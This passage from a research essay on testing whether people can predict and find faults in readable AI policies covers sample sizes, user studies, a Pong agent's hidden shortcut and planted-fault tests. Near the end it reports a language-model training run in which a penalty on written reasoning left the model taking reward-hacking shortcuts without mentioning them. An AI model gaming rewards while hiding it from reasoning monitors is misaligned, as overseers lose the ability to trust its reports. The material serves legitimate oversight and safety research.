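A reader's prediction score, like fidelity, depends on which states are tested. For example, two engineers might each have a slightly wrong idea of the two-test pole policy. One remembers it as "push towards the side the pole leans". The other knows both tests but assumes that the agent also turns the cart back before it reaches the end of the track.

| State | Policy | "Push towards the lean" | "Turns back at the end" |
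|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: leaning left by 0.06 and swinging left, cart near the centre | Left | Left | Left |
| Near a threshold: leaning left by 0.01 and still, cart near the centre | Right | Left | Right |
| Unvisited in training: leaning right by 0.01 and still, cart almost at the right-hand end | Right | Right | Left |

The engineer who remembers only the lean scores 90 percent on a test with 18 states like the first and two like the second, but 50 percent on a test with ten of each. The other engineer scores 100 percent on both tests, and only the last kind of state reveals the mistake.

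Random states from the policy's own runs are the right choice for estimating how well people will predict its ordinary behaviour. These states may be easy, though, because a competent policy spends much of its time in situations where the action is obvious. States near a threshold show whether readers know the details of the rule, and researchers can find them by looking for pairs of similar states with different actions. Qian and Zhao's method already does something similar by searching for a state on the boundary between each pair of actions, which gives 36 states for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man.

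States that never came up in training are often the most important for safety, since nothing in training corrected the policy's behaviour there. Someone who has only watched the agent has not seen it in such states and must assume it will act reasonably, whereas a reader of the printed rule can see, for example, that it does not use the cart's position.

An average over all these states would hide differences between groups of states, so researchers should report accuracy separately for each group. The questions should also cover the whole policy. For example, a decision tree three tests deep can have eight end points, and four questions can reach at most half of them.

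### How many readers

Suppose researchers expect people to predict 80 percent of actions correctly from a tree and 70 percent from a text. They give each format to a separate group and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The approximate number of answers they need in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two expected accuracies. Here that is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 answers.

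Answers from the same person are not independent, because someone who misunderstands the tree will tend to get several questions wrong. With m questions per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's answers, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five questions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Each group then needs about 640 answers from 128 people, rather than the 290 answers from 58 people that would be enough if the answers were independent. The two groups together need 256 people.

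A larger difference takes fewer people to detect. If the expected accuracies were 90 and 60 percent, 13 people in each group would be enough. A study with a dozen or so people can therefore show that a tree is far easier to predict than a network, but probably not that one tree is somewhat easier to predict than another. Giving every participant every format, as Silva and colleagues did, usually reduces the number of people needed, but what people learn from one format may help them with the next.

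Adding more readers does not make up for testing too few states. If all 256 people answer the same five questions, the researchers will learn very precisely how well people predict the policy in those five states, but little about how well they predict it in others. Giving each person a different random set of states costs almost nothing extra in an online study.

### Whether tracing measures only arithmetic

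A person may be able to follow a printed tree without understanding what the policy is doing. In the Ms. Pac-Man trees, for example, a network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree compares some of them with thresholds. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the numbers have no explicit meaning. In their worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 12 (8,494) is below 14,173, feature 4 (531) is below 2,305, and feature 2 (5,753) is below 6,695. A person could make all these comparisons correctly without knowing what is on the screen.

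Tracing is still worth testing, because people who can't follow a rule when it is written in front of them won't manage anything harder. A low score is therefore enough to reject a claim of simulatability. Some jobs also consist mainly of tracing. For example, an investigator who has the logged state from just before an accident may only need to establish that the controller followed its published rule.

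A high score on a prediction test may show only that readers can compare numbers. Researchers could test this by giving one group a tree with the real variable names and another group the same tree with labels such as "feature 12". If both groups do equally well, the questions probably test only arithmetic. The lunar lander trees that Qian and colleagues trained would suit this experiment because their variables are physical quantities. In one example, the lander is falling at 0.58 and barely rotating, and the tree fires the main engine. A reader who sees the variable names can understand why that action makes sense, as well as predict it.

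Researchers can also make the test harder by taking the policy away after a few minutes and asking for predictions from memory, which rewards people who have grasped the rule as a whole. Or they can ask what would have to change for the policy to act differently. Gyevnar and Towers describe two versions of this counterfactual task, in which participants either choose from a set of altered states or edit the state themselves. Both versions require participants to consider the branches that the policy did not take.

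Meaningful names can lower scores too. A reader who sees "vertical velocity" may stop following the tree and predict what a good pilot would do. This works as long as the policy acts sensibly, so a test with only sensible decisions cannot show whether readers are following the policy or relying on their knowledge of landing. Researchers can find out by including states in which the policy acts foolishly. Readers who predict those actions correctly must be using the policy itself, although they may not realise that the actions are mistakes.

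## Whether people can find what is wrong with a policy

Someone who predicts every push of the two-test pole policy can still approve it for a machine on which it will eventually run the cart off its track. A reader can predict a push from the policy and one state, but to find a fault they must think of a state, or a sequence of states, in which the policy does the wrong thing, and know what it should have done instead.

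Approving a policy therefore requires a much broader claim than predicting an action:

for every starting state that can arise, the run that π produces meets the requirement.

A single bad run refutes this claim, but good runs prove it only if they cover every case, which is rarely possible. An agent that chooses among four moves for 30 steps has 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible plans, so a reader has to reason about large groups of them at once.

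To find a fault, a reader also needs to know what the policy should do, which usually isn't written in the policy. A reader who checks the pole policy line by line will find nothing wrong with any line, because its fault is a missing test.

### Judging whether a rule guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues had found no paper that tested its claims about temporal logic on outside readers. They ran an experiment on this kind of judgement, using a game of capture the flag on a grid in which blue agents have to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. In each case, participants saw the starting positions and a temporal-logic rule that the blue agents' plans had to obey. They chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rule wins, no plan can obey it, or some plans that obey it lose.

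An invented rule shows why this is hard. Suppose a blue agent starts at home in row 5, the flag is eight squares to the right in the same row, and a red agent stands between them in row 2. The rule is:

```
always,     steps 0 to 10:    row > 3
eventually, steps 0 to 10:    at the flag
eventually, steps 11 to 30:   at home
```

A plan that goes out and back along row 5 obeys the rule and wins. But the restriction on rows ends at step 10, so a plan that returns along row 2 also obeys the rule, and it runs into the red agent. The correct answer is that some plans that obey the rule lose, but a reader who stops after finding the winning plan will approve the rule.

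The 62 participants judged 30 cases each, after instructions and practice questions. Most were volunteers from the general public, and 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants answered an average of 45 percent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33 percent. But the rule guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases the researchers drew from, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

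Participants approved valid rules significantly more often than they rejected them, but they did the same with rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all the plans a rule allows.

A reader's tendency to approve policies matters more than the reader's average score, because people will act on the approval. Suppose half of all policies are faulty, and a reader approves 80 percent of the sound ones and 60 percent of the faulty ones. The reader is right 60 percent of the time, but only 57 percent of the approved policies are sound (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). A stricter reader, who approves 30 percent of sound policies and 10 percent of faulty ones, is also right 60 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the policies this reader approves are sound. A study of fault-finding should therefore report accuracy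 separately for sound and faulty policies.

Unfamiliar notation does not seem to explain the low scores. Accuracy did not differ significantly between cases that showed the rule as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, though participants tended to prefer the text. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with score (0.28).

Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were highly confident either way, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed which of their approvals to distrust.

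The task differs from checking a learned policy in ways that could make it harder. Siu and colleagues wrote the scenarios for the experiment, and the rules restrict an agent's plans without specifying every action. A policy with one fixed action per state gives a reader fewer possibilities to consider, because it produces a single run from each starting position if the game has no randomness. The task was easy in other ways, because the enemies stood still, the rules were short, and participants knew exactly what counted as winning.

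### What practice with examples changed

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Siu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples would help. The agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps while staying more than one square away from stationary opponents. The 55 participants each judged ten rules, this time only as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 percent.

One group read the rules and answered. The other two had to draw plans on the grid to support each answer. To call a rule valid, they drew three plans that obeyed it and won, and to call it invalid, they drew one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these two groups, software rejected any plan that broke the rule.

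| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with feedback from software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans roughly doubled the time but did not significantly change accuracy. The F statistic and p-value printed for this comparison don't match, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point, but neither value is evidence of a real difference. However, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. With about 15 people per group and scores this variable, it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. It also covered a single session, and the benefits of this teaching method may take longer to appear.

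The plans participants drew may explain why drawing them helped so little. In the group without feedback, about a third of the plans broke the rule they were meant to follow. Participants who wrongly approved a faulty rule were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than those who rightly rejected it. This makes sense because three winning plans are often easy to find even for a bad rule, and they are no evidence that every plan the rule allows will win. Some participants who rejected a faulty rule supported that correct answer with a losing plan the rule did not allow.

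One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "trying to get tagged". Reading the rule this way means searching for the worst plan it permits, which is what a reader needs to find. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for such cases at work, like lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than experts in logic. They also suggest that software could show readers plans that only just satisfy a rule.

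The overall score rose from 45 percent in the original experiment to 65 percent in the follow-up, but most of the increase could come from having two possible answers instead of three. Participants beat random guessing by about 12 percentage points in the original experiment and 15 in the follow-up. The follow-up found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the evidence for a tendency to approve is weaker than the evidence for low accuracy.

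### Misread rules and wrong requirements

A reader who considers every case will still miss a fault if they misunderstand the rule. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write linear temporal logic, a related language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their participants included students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the language before.

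When translating formulas into English, a class of 57 students got 23 percent wrong and the researchers got 15 percent wrong. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47 percent for the students and 28 percent for the researchers. These rates are probably higher than they would be for typical formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round.

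About half of the students misread "until". In this logic, "A until B" requires B to happen at some point, but many readers think that A may continue forever. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to hold still until an operator gives the go-ahead, and to hold still forever if the go-ahead never comes. If the engineer writes this rule with "until", it also requires the go-ahead to come. A planner that can influence the operator's signal then has to make sure that the signal arrives, when the engineer only wanted the robot to wait for it.

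Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in writing formulas. The formula for "if an obstacle is near, brake at the next step" applies only to the first moment of a run unless "always" comes before it. The English sentence sounds as if it applies throughout, so a reader who checks the English will not notice the omission.

These mistakes also affect fault-finding with solvers, because a person has to write the requirement that the solver checks, and writing was the task with the most errors.

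Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found a tendency to answer "yes" similar to the one in their own experiment. Overall accuracy was higher than in the flag game, perhaps because each question concerned one sequence instead of all possible ones.

### A clear model and a large error

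In principle, a reader should find a fault most easily when the faulty case and the model's formula are side by side on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using a model that predicts New York apartment prices from a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw the model as a black box. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions predicted almost exactly the same prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

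In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. Participants who could see that weight corrected the error less than those who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

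The researchers attribute this to information overload. They think participants overlooked the strange apartment because they were busy with the weights. Two further experiments support that explanation. In one, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with the clear model then corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared.

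This study concerns house prices, not a policy, and most of its participants were not experts in housing or statistics. But it is large, randomised and repeated, and it separates two abilities that papers on readable policies often treat as one. The same display made people better at predicting the model and worse at noticing its mistake. A high score on a prediction test is therefore no evidence that readers will catch faults, and an operator following a printed tree might miss an odd reading that someone without the tree would notice.

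### Recognising a bad goal

An agent may pursue the wrong goal through actions that each look reasonable, so that the fault is visible only when someone considers the actions together. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* reports an experiment in which 100 people tried to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained one agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and chose among the four goals, so random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

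| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most influence the next action | 22.5% |

Participants did about as well as chance with the two explanations that cover only the next action. With the description in words, they chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although these were the right answers only half the time. The researchers suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was playing sensibly. Of the 48 answers that participants gave with the highest confidence, only 21 percent were right.

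The reward forecast worked much better for the agent that was trying to lose a life, with about half of the answers correct. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. This clue would not help people identify an agent whose harmful goal earns positive rewards.

All four explanations were post-hoc accounts of neural networks, so the results do not show how well people would do with a readable policy. But a path through a decision tree also explains a single action. It adds the conditions that led to the action, but it may reveal just as little about the goal. The participants also had an advantage that few readers of a real policy have, because the agent's true goal was always on the list. Without the list, they would have had to realize unprompted that an agent's goal might be to lose.

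### Repairing a program that is known to be faulty

Readers did better when they knew that something was wrong. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve programs that LEAPS had learned. The programs use loops, conditions and simple commands such as "move" to control an agent that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The researchers chose programs for three tasks on which the agent earned less than the maximum reward. Participants raised the reward by an average of 97 percent with three edits and 125 percent with five.

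These figures partly reflect the choice of programs. Across training runs, LEAPS had average rewards of 0.81, 0.45 and 0.45 on the three tasks. Raising all three to the maximum of 1 would be a mean improvement of only 89 percent, so the programs that participants edited must have been worse than usual. The paper's acknowledgements thank three people for taking part in the experiment, which suggests the sample was very small.

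Even so, the participants did something that nobody could do by reading a neural network. But the study does not show that they would have noticed the faults without being asked to fix them. It also measured success by reward, so it could not detect faults that leave the reward unchanged or increase it.

### A Pong agent that relied on the wrong paddle

The strongest case for readable policies concerns a fault of exactly that kind. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agents. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

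1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as their positions.
2. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds.
3. A decision tree chooses an action from these quantities.

The researchers trained a small neural network to choose the actions, then used VIPER to distil it into the tree. In their main experiments, they took the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of from a learned extractor, so leakage was not a concern.

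In Pong, the agent won by about 17 points on average in a game to 21, better than the human score of about 15 used for comparison, and nothing in its results suggested a fault. But when Delfosse and colleagues displayed the path through the decision tree for one moment of a game, the decision depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's, so the agent seemed to be largely ignoring the ball.

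The game's designers had programmed the enemy paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay, so an agent that copies the enemy's position will usually be in the right place to return the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found that the correlation between the enemy paddle's height and the ball's was above 99 percent by two standard measures and 96 percent by a third. Someone watching ordinary play would see the agent's paddle move with the ball and have no reason to suspect a problem.

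The researchers formed a hypothesis from the displayed path and tested it by making the enemy paddle invisible. The paddle kept playing, so the ball behaved as before, but the agent's score fell to about the level of random play. Neural agents that the researchers had trained directly on the screen image failed in the same way. Maps of what influenced those agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reassuring, but the maps did not show that the agents would fail when they couldn't see the enemy paddle.

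Hiding an object also gives an agent an input it never saw in training, which could lower its score for other reasons. Delfosse and colleagues therefore used another version of the game, in which the enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This breaks the link between the enemy and the ball without removing anything from the screen. They report that the results on the altered games cast doubt on the reassuring maps.

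The researchers repaired the agent by removing the enemy from the list of objects it could use and training it again. The guided agent could then play both the standard game and the one with the invisible enemy, and its average score in the standard game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before. This repair relied on the objects being named, because a network that reads the whole screen would have had no "enemy" entry to delete.

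The altered game provides most of the evidence. A single path shows what the tree tested at one moment, and other paths might have used the ball. If the researchers had published only the path and their interpretation of it, readers would have had a plausible story about a winning policy. The policy's collapse when the enemy was hidden showed that it did depend heavily on the enemy. But without the path, the researchers might never have thought of hiding the enemy, since there are many ways to alter a game and most reveal nothing.

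The case is a little less direct because the tree was distilled from another policy, so the displayed path is firm evidence only about the tree. The separately trained neural agents collapsed, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the game and that many kinds of agent learn it. If so, the tree led the researchers to a weakness in other agents, whose policies nobody could read.

People can find some faults without a readable policy. In Kangaroo, another Atari game, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but the agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. Anyone who watched a game could see this. In Skiing, the researchers attempted a repair by adding a reward for staying close to the flags, which led the agent to stop between them. This was also visible on the screen, and the researchers then added a reward for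 speed.

The researchers who found the Pong fault had also built the system, chosen its concepts and studied the game. They knew that a good player watches the ball, so the policy's use of the distance between the paddles looked wrong to them. A reader who knew less about Pong might think that comparing the paddles was a sensible way to track the opponent. The experiment did not measure how many other readers would notice the fault, or how many faults the researchers missed in the trees for the other eight games.

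## What alignment work should demand before relying on such a policy

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong agent's fault before anyone relied on the agent. More is at stake when approval of a policy leads people to relax precautions around a machine. An operator who hears that engineers have read and understood the policy may stop watching the controller, raise its speed limit or disconnect the emergency cut-off.

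Removing a monitor because readers have reviewed the policy can increase failures. In a hypothetical case, a monitor stops 95 percent of the failures that a controller's faults would cause, and a review removes the faults behind 80 percent of those failures. If the operator keeps both, and their misses are unrelated, 1 percent of the failures get through. If the operator keeps only the review, 20 percent get through, four times the 5 percent that got through with the monitor alone. The review would have to remove the faults behind at least 95 percent of the failures to replace the monitor without making things worse.

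The amount of evidence to demand depends on which safeguards the approval will replace. A readable policy that stays under the same monitoring as a neural network needs little evidence, because approving it by mistake would change almost nothing.

### Four views of what is enough

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* treats the readable form as the safeguard, and other researchers share this view. Their best argument is that no user study can repair an unfaithful explanation, since people who perfectly understand a wrong explanation are still wrong about the machine. A readable policy can also be checked again whenever someone has a new suspicion about it.

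Rudin's requirement is stricter than the standard applied in many papers that rely on it. According to Suh and colleagues, Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models whose design draws on experts' understanding of the field. The Ms. Pac-Man trees, which test numbers with no explicit meaning, would not qualify. Expert involvement is not enough either, since Suh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped create.

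Suh, Siu, Gyevnar, Towers and their colleagues argue for testing with people. Suh and colleagues call good algorithmic performance and a few sample outputs circumstantial evidence at most. Gyevnar and Towers add that an explanation designed to help a researcher debug an agent may not help an end user decide when to trust it, so a study with one audience is not enough evidence for another. The case for testing with people is hard to dispute for claims about prediction and fault-finding, because people do both. But not every claim needs participants. For example, researchers can determine whether the printed policy is the deployed one by comparing logs.

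The case for proxy measures is practical. Kohler and colleagues compared 15 types of policy. In the earlier example, detecting a difference between 70 and 80 percent accuracy took 128 readers per group, so testing all 15 types would need 1,920 people for a single task. A script can count the tests in every tree in seconds, which matters because developers may change their method dozens of times before publishing it. The count is usually good enough for comparing two trees over the same variables. But a tree half the size of its rival can still be too large to check, so a comparison is not enough to justify approving a policy.

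Two position papers from 2026 judge interpretability by what it lets people do. One of them, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026), calls work actionable if its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research. It grades work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well someone has tested that the action helps. The Pong repair does well on both counts, because the researchers deleted one named input and tested the retrained agent. Such cases are a small part of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

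Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A unit that responds to these people could be detecting doctors or men, and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Only examples that separate the two can show which it detects. Anyone watching the Pong agent faced a similar ambiguity between the enemy's paddle and the ball. The tree's rules resolved it because they referred to the paddle by name, but a learned concept called "target height" would have left it unresolved.

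Orgad and colleagues write about deep networks, and their test needs some adjustment before anyone uses it to approve a policy. Even if a finding leads to a successful repair, other faults can remain. They also ask that a method beat standard baselines, and a natural baseline for readable policies is watching the agent. People could see that the Kangaroo agent was punching monkeys without reading anything. If people who watch a video catch as many faults as people who read the tree, the tree has not made the review any safer.

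Much of the disagreement disappears once the claims are separated. Rudin's argument is strongest on whether the policy shown is the policy that acts, but the best case for human tests concerns what readers can do with that policy. Proxies can rank similar policies. Actionability is a good test of whether readers can find faults, if there is a comparison group. Only the first view would let an operator remove a safeguard because of a policy's form, and the experiments on temporal logic and apartment prices are good reasons not to remove one on that basis.

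### What human studies cost

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts are hard to recruit for user studies, especially experts who have not worked on the tool. Many papers use college students instead, which is questionable if the intended users are pilots or doctors.

These costs are a good reason not to demand a study from every paper that presents a faster way of learning trees. A paper that describes its policy as "a tree with 12 tests" instead of "an interpretable policy" doesn't need one. Only researchers who want to claim that people can predict the policy or find its faults would then have to pay for a study.

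For alignment researchers, the cost of testing a policy's interpretability is often modest compared with what depends on the result. In a fault-finding test with 58 policies, at ten minutes each, one reader needs just under ten hours. Fifteen readers need 145 hours, which costs $4,350 at $30 an hour or $21,750 at $150 an hour, plus the time to prepare the materials. A company that wants to run a machine without a supervisor can easily afford that, though it is a lot for a student's paper.

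Researchers can also save money by running the automatic checks first. If the printed tree does not match the deployed controller, they do not need to recruit readers. Gyevnar and Towers call for standardised benchmarks, and a shared collection of policies with known faults would spare each laboratory from making its own. A laboratory that trained its readers or tuned its displays on the shared faults would need new faults for the final test.

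### A standard for each claim

The standard in the table below is a proposal. Its tests come mostly from the work described so far. The choice of minimum evidence, the refuting results and the substitute wordings are new, and no journal or laboratory has adopted them.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would refute it | Wording a paper may use without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy shown is the policy that acts | A list of all neural parts, and a replay of logged states through the printed policy | Any mismatch beyond a tolerance stated in advance | "A tree distilled from the controller, with 97 percent fidelity on the controller's states" |
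| Its symbols mean what their names say | A comparison of each learned concept with the true quantity, in ordinary and high-stakes states, and a test that changes other variables one at a time | The concept is often wrong, or an unrelated variable changes its value enough to change the action | "A learned unit, which we label 'enemy near'" |
| A reader can predict its actions | Predictions by outside readers from the intended audience, on states chosen by a fixed rule, with a comparison group that does not see the policy | Readers miss the accuracy stated in advance, or do no better than the comparison group | "A tree with 12 tests and a longest path of five" |
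| A reader can find what is wrong with it | Planted faults and sound policies, judged by readers who did not build the system | Readers reject faulty policies no more often than sound ones, or miss more faults than the stated limit | "By reading the tree, we found that it ignores the cart's position" |

The table gives no required accuracy for predictions because the requirement depends on the job. An accident investigator has time to trace one decision and recheck it, but an operator with one second to stop a machine needs to be right almost every time, without a calculator. Researchers should state the required accuracy, the audience and the conditions before they collect any answers.

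Requiring researchers to specify a result that would refute their claim also forces them to make the claim more specific. Almost no experiment could refute "the policy is interpretable," but a test with machine operators could refute "machine operators can predict the next push in at least 90 percent of ordinary states." Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly complains that AI companies' statements on the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove.

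Safety reports have already begun to split their arguments in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of August, makes numbered claims and qualifies each one separately. For example, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, but it is only "somewhat unlikely" that training produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. The report lists its limitations separately, including the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A paper on a readable policy makes fewer claims and could do the same in half a page.

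### Testing readers with planted faults

A planted fault is a defect that someone puts into a policy on purpose, to test whether readers find it. For the pole policy, a test could work as follows:

1. The organisers write down what the policy must do, such as keeping the pole up and the cart on its track for an hour.
2. They collect policies that meet the requirement and put one fault into each of half of them. They might reverse a threshold's sign, delete the test on the cart's position or swap two actions.
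3. They confirm with a simulator or a solver that the faulty policies break the requirement and the sound ones meet it.
4. Readers who did not build the system see the policies in random order, without knowing how many are faulty. They either approve each policy or name the fault and a state in which it matters.
5. The organisers count how many faults the readers found and how many sound policies they rejected.

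The organisers should count it as a miss when a reader rejects a faulty policy for the wrong reason, because that reader has not found the fault. The third step guards against mislabelling a faulty policy as sound. If the organisers relied on the 500-step benchmark, they could call the two-test pole policy sound, and a reader who noticed that it ignores the cart's position would lose a point for a false alarm.

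If readers find each fault independently with probability p, they find all n faults with probability pⁿ. Readers with a true detection rate of 90 percent or lower would therefore find all of 29 faults with probability at most 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. Finding 29 out of 29 supports a detection rate above 90 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 28 faults the probability is 0.052, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

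Higher rates or occasional misses require more faults:

| Detection rate to support, at 95 percent confidence | Faults needed if readers miss none | Faults needed if readers miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

To replace a monitor that stops 95 percent of failures, the operator would need the result in the middle row, because a perfect score on 29 faults would not be enough. The planted faults would also have to resemble the real ones.

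A failed test is less informative than a passed one. Readers with a true detection rate of 95 percent have only a 23 percent chance of finding all 29 faults. Missing one or two does not show that they are bad at the task, so papers should report how many faults the readers found and the range of detection rates consistent with that number, as well as whether the readers passed.

The test includes sound policies because a reader who rejects everything would also catch all 29 flawed ones. If readers reject none of 29 sound policies, the same calculation supports a false-alarm rate below 10 percent. A few false alarms may be acceptable, since each requires only a second look. But if a reviewer objects to every third policy, people may soon stop taking the objections seriously.

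The detection rate applies only to the kind of fault tested. Readers who catch 29 reversed signs might still overlook a missing variable. The 29 results would also hardly be independent, because a reader who spots the first reversed sign will look for the same fault in every later tree. The organisers should draw faults at random from a written list of types and report results for each type. To support a detection rate above 90 percent for each of five types, they would need 145 faults, 29 of each type, and readers would have to catch them all.

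Faults that people invent may also be easier to find than those that training produces. Nobody would have thought to plant the Pong agent's dependence on the enemy paddle. Organisers could get closer to such cases by creating conditions that encourage a fault instead of planting one. They could train some agents in a game where an irrelevant object reveals the right action and others in a game where it does not. Hiding or moving the object would then show which trees depend on it. The organisers would know what to look for, but training would determine how it appears in the tree.

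A comparison group should see videos of the same agents, with their scores, but not the policies. Any advantage that people who read the policies have over this group comes from the readable form. The readable form could also make people do worse, as it did in the first apartment-price experiment.

### When training acts on the readable part

Even good evidence can go out of date if training continues. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (solutions that earn reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

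Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, became 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

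When Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Concept bottlenecks face a similar danger, because joint training can make a concept leak while its name stays the same.

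The analogy fails for a decision tree that controls the agent by itself. A language model can take a shortcut that it leaves out of its written reasoning, but such a tree acts only on the tests it contains. Training can make the tree longer or its goal worse, but the tree still determines the action. Bottlenecks are also trained differently from the model in the Google run. Google's penalty applied to the text itself, while a bottleneck's concept labels usually make its values more accurate, although the reward may make them less so. The Google run is therefore evidence that optimisation can make a readable account stop matching behaviour, but not of how often this happens in bottlenecks. The leakage experiments are better evidence for that.

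Readers' approval becomes weaker evidence that a tree is sound when developers optimise for that approval. In a hypothetical set of 100 candidates, 50 are sound, 30 have faults that readers notice and 20 have faults that they miss. The readers approve 70, which reduces the share of faulty policies from 50 to 29 percent. A second review by the same readers would not help, because they cannot see any of the remaining faults. Training that rewards approval directly would reward making a fault harder to notice as much as removing it.

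Developers should keep some readers and some planted faults out of development and use them once, to test the final policy. They should also repeat the automatic checks after any retraining. Whether they need to repeat the human tests depends on what changed. Doubling a tree's length probably affects how well people can read it, but moving one threshold slightly probably doesn't.

### Outside judgement on whether the evidence suffices

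Someone other than the policy's developers should decide whether the evidence is good enough. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has recently provided this kind of outside review for arguments far broader than any claim about a decision tree. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

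A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. For example, a readable controller may well be safe, but if its readers would have approved a dangerous one just as readily, their approval is not evidence of safety. One way to test this is to plant faults in a policy and see whether readers catch them.

METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. It examined the company's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and promised another if the final version differed in important ways. Reviewers of a policy could likewise approve a claim on condition that the wording is weakened.

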